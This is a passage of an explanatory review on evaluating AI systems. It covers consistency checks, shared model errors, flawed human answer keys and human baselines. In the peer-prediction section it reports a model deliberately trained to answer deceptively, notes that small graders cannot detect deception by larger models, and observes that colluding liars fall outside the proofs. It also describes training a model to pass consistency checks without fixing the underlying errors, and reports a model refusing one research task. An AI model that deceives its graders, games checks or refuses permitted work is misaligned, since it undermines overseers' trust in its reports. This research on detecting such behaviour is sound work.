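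Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. But when the researchers repeated identical questions, this randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations they had found by rewording.

### Bail decisions

People may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail and still agree that a worse criminal record shouldn't improve the suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail in 1,560 cases based on real criminal records, then made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version.

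They also used 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

These tests are reliable only if their rules hold. A rewording that changes the meaning of a fact may also change the correct prediction, so the researchers checked the rewordings by hand.

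### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

Judging forecasters by outcomes is slow because a 70% forecast can be judged only together with others like it, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. It takes about 80 such forecasts to reduce the 95% margin of error on the success rate to 10 percentage points.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether inconsistency could give an earlier warning. The study used eight language models with various prompts, ten consistency rules, and questions whose outcomes the researchers knew but which came too late to be in the models' training data. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. It measured inconsistency by the profit a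 trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The table shows the correlation between the Brier score and inconsistency for some of the rules. A correlation of 1 would mean that the Brier score rose exactly linearly with inconsistency, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass.

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
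|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but on the news questions, those that broke the negation rule more tended to be more accurate. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy arises because better models do better on both. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency measure was thus only a slightly better guide to accuracy than an exam unrelated to forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise, did better, with correlations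 of 0.85 and 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can run these checks now, but nobody yet knows whether a relationship found over a few months also holds over several years.

Forecasting models have since improved greatly. In July 2026, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, and new systems can enter the main ranking only after 50 days. In another contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that the latest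 difference could easily be luck.

Simple contradictions have also become rarer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two basic rules about the possible outcomes of an event. OpenAI's o1-mini had earlier failed more than half of the negation tests by Paleka and colleagues, with contradictions at least as bad as giving an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the questions and scoring differed, but testers will probably need harder rules to tell the best models apart.

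### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the two conditional rules in the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%, and one other rule that involves adding probabilities. A slightly cleverer forecaster could pass all ten by treating every basic question as the toss of a fair coin, independent of the others, and calculating the other probabilities correctly, such as 25% for "A and B" and 75% for "A or B". Nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against it, even though its forecasts would use no information about the world.

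Similarly, a chess program that rated every position as a draw would satisfy all four chess rules, and a judge who denied bail to everyone would pass the bail test. Andrews notes that a complete test of probabilities finds every inconsistency in the answers it checks, but consistent beliefs can still be "arbitrary".

More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. If a program passes 400,000 randomly chosen checks, then by the 3/n rule it probably breaks the rule being tested less than once in 130,000 times. But the checks don't measure how often its answers are consistent with each other and still wrong.

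### Agreement between models

Mutual-consistency methods compare the answers of different models and treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. This works well if the models make independent errors. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

Real models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

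An extreme case comes from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), in which 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. If each had picked a wrong option at random, the chance of this would have been about one in 10^34. (A mistake in the answer key could also produce such a result.)

Ranking models by agreement is especially unfair to a model that is better than the rest. Suppose three models give the same wrong answers to 20 of 100 questions, and a newer model makes only five errors, all on other questions. The older models agree with one another on all 100 questions, while the newer one agrees with them on only 75. The newer model ranks last, although it is right 95% of the time and the others only 80%. Having models rank one another's anonymous answers, as in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), doesn't remove the problem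 if the judges share a misconception.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a model for giving answers that help to predict other models' answers, even if they disagree. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model called the expert

1. estimates how likely another model is to give the answer it gave;
2. reads the answer of the model being tested and makes the estimate again;
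3. gives the tested model a score equal to the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.

The score is log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1 if the estimate rises from 20% to 40%, and −1 if it falls from 20% to 10%. A model that understands a tricky problem may also help the expert predict the usual wrong answer, so it can score well without agreeing with everyone.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same prior beliefs, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. With a large and varied group of models, this remains approximately true even if their beliefs differ. In one experiment, they trained a model to give deceptive answers and then used peer prediction scores to retrain it. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the scores came from a model about 60 times smaller. When a small model graded answers directly, it was worse than random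 guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times its size.

These results concern honesty more than correctness. An honest model reports what it believes, and if the other models share its false belief, its wrong answer can help predict theirs just as well as a right answer would. The proofs also don't cover models that coordinate their lies.

### How much shared error can we detect?

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and up to 5% of the time if they weren't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula

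shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average they found for models' text answers, the shared error rate would be 2.1%, four times the rate for independent errors. Pairing models from different developers hardly reduced shared errors.

To find some of the errors that models share without using an answer key, researchers asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs of claims, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors. It misses the other four, where both models accept the false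 claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as a correct answer.

No amount of similar data can rule out such errors. Two models might accept the first claim and reject the second in every pair. They would be perfect if the first claims were all true and wrong every time if they were all false, but their answers would be the same in both cases. On three sets of real questions, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check could prove errors in only 2% to 11%.

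### Training a model to pass

A consistency check is most informative if the system's developers didn't train it to pass. Training can remove a contradiction without removing the error behind it. The forecaster who said 60% and 50% could change the numbers to 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. This would reduce the average Brier score by 0.0025 whether or not the event happened. But if the event's real chance was 10%, both forecasts would still be off by 45 points, and the negation check would no longer detect a problem.

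Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers in this way. It became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. In an earlier experiment, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

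Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar effect in simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a language model's internal activity. When they trained the classifiers on single claims, contradictions revealed between 20% and 98% of shared errors, depending on the questions and the type of classifier. Training on both claims in each pair lowered the range to between 5% and 77%, because the classifiers learned to give opposite answers to opposite claims and so more of their errors were consistent.

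Training on real outcomes doesn't have this drawback. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, rewarded a model for accurate forecasts of about 50,000 news events, and its long-term forecasts also became more consistent. They had not rewarded consistency, so the improvement is better evidence that the model had learned something about the world. Developers who do train for consistency can reserve some rules for testing. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI system invent new checks that the model is likely to fail.

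## What follows when human graders disagree or are wrong?

Most tests of AI systems that sort things into categories use human labels as the answer key, so a system loses marks whenever it is right and the labellers are wrong. Suppose the human labels are right on 90 of 100 items and a system is right on 98. If the system's two errors fall on items that people labelled correctly, it loses marks for those errors and for its 10 right answers on the items people mislabelled, so it scores 88%.

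A worse system can score higher by making the same mistakes as the labellers.

| System | Right answers | Human mistakes it repeats | Score against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 98 | 0 | 88% |
| Weaker system | 90 | 5 | 90% |
| Exact copy of the labels | 90 | 10 | 100% |

Even a perfect system would score only 90% on this test.

### How accurate can the graders be?

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a system's agreement with human labels from its oracle accuracy (its accuracy against the true labels). Even if we can't observe the true labels, we can measure how often people agree with each other, and that rate limits how high people's accuracy can be.

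Suppose two annotators are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They are both right, and therefore agree, on a share a² of the items. They may also agree on some wrong answers, so their agreement rate is at least a², and a is at most the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree on 81% of items, each is right on at most 90%.

For K annotators, Xu and colleagues average the agreement over all pairs and take the square root:

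U = √( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) ),

where ℓᵢ is the label from annotator i. U is an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy. The sum also pairs each annotator with themselves, and these pairs always agree, so the limit is too generous for small groups. With three annotators and 81% agreement between any two, U is 93%.

Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate limit that leaves out the self-pairs, which gives 90% in this case. This limit can be slightly too low. If one annotator is always right and another is right 80% of the time, they agree on 80% of items, so the approximate limit is 89.4%, but their average accuracy is 90%.

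### How accurate must the system be?

A system agrees with a human label when both are right or when both make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that, on items people got wrong, the system gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Under that assumption, its oracle accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels. In the example, the strong system agrees with 88% of the labels, so its oracle accuracy is at least 88%.

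If this minimum is higher than the limit for the annotators, the system is superhuman compared with the average annotator. The strong system is right on 98 items but fails this test, because 88% is below 90%. More annotators would help. If five people choose between two labels and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. A system that is right 98% of the time would agree with the majority on about 97% of items, well above the annotators' strict limit of 92.5%.

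Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on three tasks. Two are to judge how positive or negative a sentence is, one with two categories and the other with five. The third, called inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Annotators per item | Approximate human limit | Strict human limit | Highest agreement by a model |
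|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two categories | 3 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five categories | 3 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Inference | 5 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

By this method, the best models are superhuman at two of the tasks. The five-category result doesn't show that people are better, because the model scores at least 59.1% and people score at most 66%, so either could be higher.

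These figures come from a limited number of test items, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score. If L is the model's agreement with the human labels and N is the number of items, they choose two margins, s and t, such that L − t = √(s + U²). The score is

1 − exp(−2Ns²) − exp(−2Nt²).

Margins of 0.020 and 0.029 give the best inference model, tested on 10,000 items, a score of 99.97%. The best two-category sentiment model reaches 62%, mainly because its test had only 1,821 items. Both scores use the approximate human limit. With the strict limit, the inference model's score falls to about 71%.

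### When graders make the same mistakes

The upper limit on human accuracy holds even when annotators' errors aren't fully independent, as long as each annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that another annotator gets right as on other items. Shared mistakes raise agreement, which raises the limit and makes it harder to certify a system. For example, two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and make identical mistakes always agree, so their limit is 100%.

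The limit can fail if annotators make mistakes on different items, for example because they have different specialities. If two annotators are each right on 90% of items and never wrong on the same one, they agree on 80%, and the approximate limit is 89.4%, which is below their actual accuracy.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for the system's minimum, because a system trained on human labels can learn them. Imagine a large panel in which everyone is right on 80 of 100 items, but 60% of people make the same mistake on each of the other 20. The average person is right on 88 items, while the majority vote is wrong on all 20 of the difficult ones. A system that has learned to predict the majority vote matches the key on every item but is right on only 80. Any two people agree on about 90.4% of items, so the human limit is 95.1%. The system would therefore be classed as superhuman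 even though it is less accurate than the average person.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on images with known answers. Ten annotators had to pick the most common colour or shape among 20 to 40 objects. On colours, they were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time on images that another annotator got right, as the method requires. When the combined human label for a shape was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But these models had learned from computer-generated images, not from the annotators' labels, so they could not have learned the annotators' mistakes. For other tasks, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions.

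### When experts recheck the answer key

In some fields, experts can investigate each disagreement. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search.

At first the researchers thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. They consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, all of Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right. The original answer key would have understated Astra's accuracy, even though specialists wrote it for problems they had chosen themselves.

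Astra failed only one of the 50 problems, which asks for a differential equation matching a plotted curve. The researchers acknowledge that the solution involves "some play on the terms", so this error is debatable. They ran each problem only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate would be about 89% to 99.9%.

Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists recheck six widely used tests. On four of them, the original grading had marked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers wrong on 250 of 502 questions. The physicists concluded that the model was at fault in only 12 of those cases.

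| Reason for the rejection | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 143 | 57.2% |
| Grading program rejected a right answer | 95 | 38.0% |
| Model's error | 12 | 4.8% |

In one case the answer key gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such quantities are never negative, so their ratio can't be −√2. The model's answer of 2 − √2 was right. In another case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

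Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions, and they chose different explanations for 56 of them (29%). Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grading program. Only 22 (11% of the 196 questions) were about whether the model was at fault.

The measured error rate of an answer key also depends on what counts as an error. Ansari and colleagues found faults in at least 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, but they counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as faults. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 99 physics questions from the same exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

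### The bias from rechecking only one side

It is natural to recheck only the answers marked wrong, but this makes a system look too good. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into these groups:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Really right | 72 | 6 |
| Really wrong | 3 | 19 |

The system scores 75%, and its true accuracy is 78%. If experts recheck only the 25 answers marked wrong, they find six that are right and raise the score to 81%. They never see the three wrong answers that were marked right because the answer key contains the same mistakes. However careful the experts are, rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but not lower it.

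Many answers marked correct can be wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) relabels both the "yes" and "no" answers in a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture. For most models, the number of objects they wrongly claimed to see almost doubled on one part of the test under the new labels, because the old labels had counted many of those claims as correct.

The four physics tests have this bias because nobody rechecked the 252 questions on which the grading had accepted the model's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions and tested the model again on the other 116. Its average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but some of the increase may come from which questions were kept, since the original grading had already accepted the model's answers to 104 of them.

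On the other two tests, the physicists checked every question they covered, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired most of the faulty ones. On one of these tests, which is about condensed matter theory, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So scores can rise a lot even when checking isn't limited to the questions the model got wrong, although the repairs also required some judgement.

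Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking Astra's apparent errors but not its accepted answers, which could bias its score upward. The bias is probably small, because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers and a system is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by chance. Both could still make the same natural mistake. On one problem, two weaker systems used formulas for five-dimensional space when the question was about four-dimensional space. Some of the experts also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

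To avoid the bias, experts can recheck a random sample from each side. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which the key marks 750 right and 250 wrong. Experts recheck 100 from each group and find that four of the accepted answers are wrong and 24 of the rejected ones are right. The estimated accuracy is

0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 24% = 78%,

with a 95% interval of about 74% to 82%. The experts should also apply any correction to the key to every system they are comparing. Otherwise, the system whose complaints they investigate gets an unfair advantage.

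### Why graders should work blind

The graders should not know which answer came from the answer key, which came from the system, or how the first grader marked it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to answer 319 medical exam questions and evaluate GPT-4's answers to them. After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% on the earlier questions to 57.6% on the later ones, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The questions also differed, so the warning may not explain the whole drop.

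Seeing a proposed answer can also bias graders toward it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares labels from people who saw a suggested category for an object with labels from people who didn't. In some image collections, the suggestion made people clearly more likely to choose that category, while in another the effect was weak or absent.

Blind grading doesn't help if the graders can't find the right answer. For 97 of the 319 questions in the medical study, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer. The questions were hard, the answer key may have contained errors, and the mostly British clinicians may have followed different guidelines from those used in the American exam. Recchia and colleagues flagged these questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results.

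### Letting a system challenge the key

Another approach is to expect errors in the key and let the systems under test challenge it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, developed a protocol called audit-then-score for checking claims in long AI-written research reports. Under this protocol,

1. experts label each claim as supported or not;
2. an AI system checks the same claims and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with a label;
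3. an auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, compares the arguments and changes the label if the challenge is stronger;
4. the system gets its score against the revised labels.

To measure label quality, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. Experts working alone in their own fields judged only 60.8% of them correctly. After three rounds of auditing increasingly capable AI systems, they judged 90.9% correctly. But 120 of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so a grader who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from experts becoming more suspicious.

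The next table shows what happened to the hidden claims when experts audited an AI system. Its totals match the first round, in which the experts' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%.

| Expert's first verdict | AI system's verdict | Expert ended right | Expert ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | 0% |
| Right | Wrong | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 11.2% |

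The experts accepted most of the good challenges and rejected most of the bad ones, but they never corrected a mistake that the AI system had also made. Like one-sided rechecking, audit-then-score misses these shared mistakes because only a disagreement triggers an audit. The hidden claims at least show how often this happens.

Huang and colleagues also tested their own fact-checking system on 188 scientific claims from an older collection. The system agreed with the collection's answer key on 159 claims (84.6%), and experts reviewed only the 29 disagreements. In 12 of those, the evidence supplied with the key didn't support its label. Of the remaining 17, the experts could settle ten, and they sided with the system in four of those. The researchers extended this rate to all 17 and estimated the system's accuracy at 94.7%. If the system and the key were both wrong on eight of the 159 unreviewed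 claims, the figure would be 90.4%. The experts compared the explanations in the 17 cases without knowing which was the system's, but this couldn't correct for reviewing only disagreements.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A grader can correctly reject an answer without finding what is wrong with it. For example, someone who rejects everything will catch every flawed answer, and someone who distrusts long equations may catch many. To detect such rejections, Recchia and colleagues built five collections of solutions in which experts had confirmed or identified the errors. They asked an AI judge whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where or what the error was.

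One collection contains 648 programming problems with AI-written arguments about whether a proposed program works. Experts found flaws in 323, or about half, of even the arguments that reached the right verdict. In many cases the researchers had told the model which side to argue, so this isn't the rate at which it would make such mistakes without that instruction.

A right answer can also hide bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 worked solutions to physics problems from three AI models. Of the 154 with a right final answer, 24 (16%) had an error in the reasoning. Other AI models graded the solutions. Among flawed solutions with a wrong final answer, telling the graders the right answer raised the share they caught by 30 percentage points. There was no evidence that it helped them catch flawed solutions with a right final answer.

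A wrong answer key can mislead graders even when their job is to check the reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues gave AI graders a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions they rejected rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new rejections, the graders claimed that an intermediate step was wrong, although the reasoning was correct. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the share of flawed solutions they caught was 66 points lower than when they had the true answer. Graders should therefore judge the reasoning before they see the key.

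## Which people must a system outperform to be called superhuman?

Around 2020, language systems began to score above the "human baseline" on popular tests of language understanding, and many people called them superhuman. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten such tests, the best systems beat the human score on six. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from and concluded that they couldn't support the claim that the systems were superhuman.

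On almost all the tests, the systems answered every question while people answered only a sample, sometimes as little as 3%, which makes their scores hard to compare. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89% on a sample of 100, while one of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. The 95% interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the system may not have outperformed people.

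The tests also differed in how they combined people's answers. Most used a majority vote, but one averaged individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 88% would therefore beat their average score but not their majority vote.

Reports often didn't say who the annotators were. In those that gave the pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made some annotators careless. They also found errors in the answer keys. They didn't conclude that people were better than the systems, because the evidence was too weak to show that either.

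### The average team, the best team and everyone together

Even on identical questions, whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which human score we use. In 2025, eight teams of mathematics students and experts spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. They could use the internet but not generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares their results with those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from that year, which solved five problems (22%).

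| Comparison group | Problems solved | Share | Did o4-mini do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% | Yes |
| Best team | 6 | 26% | No |
| All eight teams combined | 8 | 35% | No |

The last row counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, which gives people eight attempts and the model one. The first row may be unfair to people, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore put human performance on these problems between the two, at around 20% to 30%.

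The best team beat o4-mini by one problem, which could easily be luck. If all eight teams had been equally good, with a 19% chance of solving each problem, there would have been about a 91% chance that at least one team solved six or more. This calculation treats the problems as equally hard, which exaggerates the role of luck. But if 15 problems were too hard for every team and the other eight problems were equally hard, the chance would still be about 85%.

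The best score also tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly. On average, the best of ten people will score about 80% and the best of 100 about 85%. On a second test, the winner's expected score would be 70%. Testers can avoid this bias by using one test to choose the best person and another to measure that person's skill.

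A benchmark can also use a typical human score instead of the best. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. That baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to the AI news site The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers switched to the median player on each level because a lucky early choice could strongly affect the old baseline.

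ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the new standard, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show that Astra is better than expert puzzle solvers. However, the baseline is the median for only the people who completed the level. In one game, only two of 14 players finished the last level, so that level's baseline is much more demanding than the typical player's performance.

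### Missing details in published baselines

Many published tests still give too little information to tell who the "humans" were or what they had to do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports introducing tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a score without the number of participants. One report stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

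Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They showed people 960 two-choice questions from ten of these tests, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image for 0.08 seconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the image for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
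| Question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first condition but only 6 did in the last. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as a standard because it best matches how models take these tests.

Even that condition understates what people can do. On V*, a test about small details in large images, people scored 60.6% in the last condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The two scores cover different numbers of questions and use different answer formats, and the new participants also couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues advise testers to allow zooming on such questions or state that the display limited the human score.

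Reporting standards now ask for much of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets one for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. It asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. It also points out that "expert" is too vague by itself, because someone can be an expert in a field that has little to do with the test.

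*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied this standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

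On one of the six, about virology, the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to choose every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one. This can change scores a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. Adding a human score to a report can therefore create a new unfair comparison if people and the model took different versions.

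### TasteVal's comparison with experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with specialists on eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. Each person or model designed experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them all. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each made one attempt at one task, and the best attempt at each task became the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 made six attempts per task. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that the model used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

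With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task is the best of about three people. That is harder to beat than the average expert, partly because the best of three attempts tends to be a lucky one. It is still below the best that anyone in the field could do, and a fourth expert might have raised it. The interval accounts for variation between tasks and between the models' attempts, but it treats the human baseline as fixed. It would probably be wider if it also accounted for which experts took part and how well they did on the day.

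Jaffe and Sherburn calculate efficiency by taking the weaker attempt's final score and finding when the stronger attempt first reached it. They count the weaker attempt as having used all 40 hours. Suppose an expert reaches a final score after 15 hours and spends the other 25 trying to improve it. A model reaches the same score after 20 hours and finishes slightly higher. The model then counts as 40/20 = 2 times as efficient as the expert, even though the expert reached that score first. The rule is defensible because the expert used the remaining hours without improving, but "2.3 times as efficient" doesn't necessarily mean that the model reached each score 2.3 times as fast.

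The figure is also indirect, because a direct comparison can't show how far a model has gone beyond the best human score. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency against an older model, Opus 5.0, and used results from several models to convert that measurement into a comparison with the experts.

The final scores are easier to interpret. Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was 1.14 times the best expert's (interval 1.01 to 1.31). This is good evidence that it can at least match the best of a few specialists on tasks like these. It refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed its estimated efficiency.

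These tasks gave researchers a clear problem and a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human baseline. The experts had not attempted these versions, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. The study also didn't test who is better at choosing which problems to work on. None of the 540 AI submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

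### Equal time, tools, pay and cost

Giving people and AI the same amount of one resource usually leaves them unequal in another. TasteVal's experts and models had the same limit on chip time, but an expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123, mostly in salary, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. Comparing results at equal chip time makes sense for a laboratory short of chips, but a company with a fixed budget would want to compare them at equal cost.

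Equal time can also favour one side. Epoch AI notes that o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and thinks the human teams could have improved substantially with more than the four and a half hours they had. The result can also depend on the AI system's settings. In TasteVal, Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the human baseline at its low reasoning setting and 1.29 times as efficient at its maximum, so a claim that it beats or loses to the experts has to include the setting.

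Tools can make an even larger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, but 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. In another test, it could also write and run programs. ARC Prize treats the result of that test separately because the human participants had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

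People also need a reason to try and a chance to learn the task. ARC-AGI-3's participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, but only $5 more for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a few rushed through the games with little effort. TasteVal's experts were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but they still had to get used to the test. An automated monitor rejected proposed experiments that were too vague or broke other rules, and it rejected 69% fewer of the experts' proposals in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. The rejections used no chip time, but the experts might have done better on a second attempt.

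### People who use AI themselves

Many people now work with AI, so outperforming someone working without it may matter little in practice. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, an AI system in 85%, and the two together in 90%. The system is better than the doctor, but a hospital that already uses both would make more mistakes if it relied on the system alone.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that researchers should put more effort into testing teams of people and AI systems. Their main reason is that tests influence what developers build, and they want AI that helps people instead of replacing them. *UpBench* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together.

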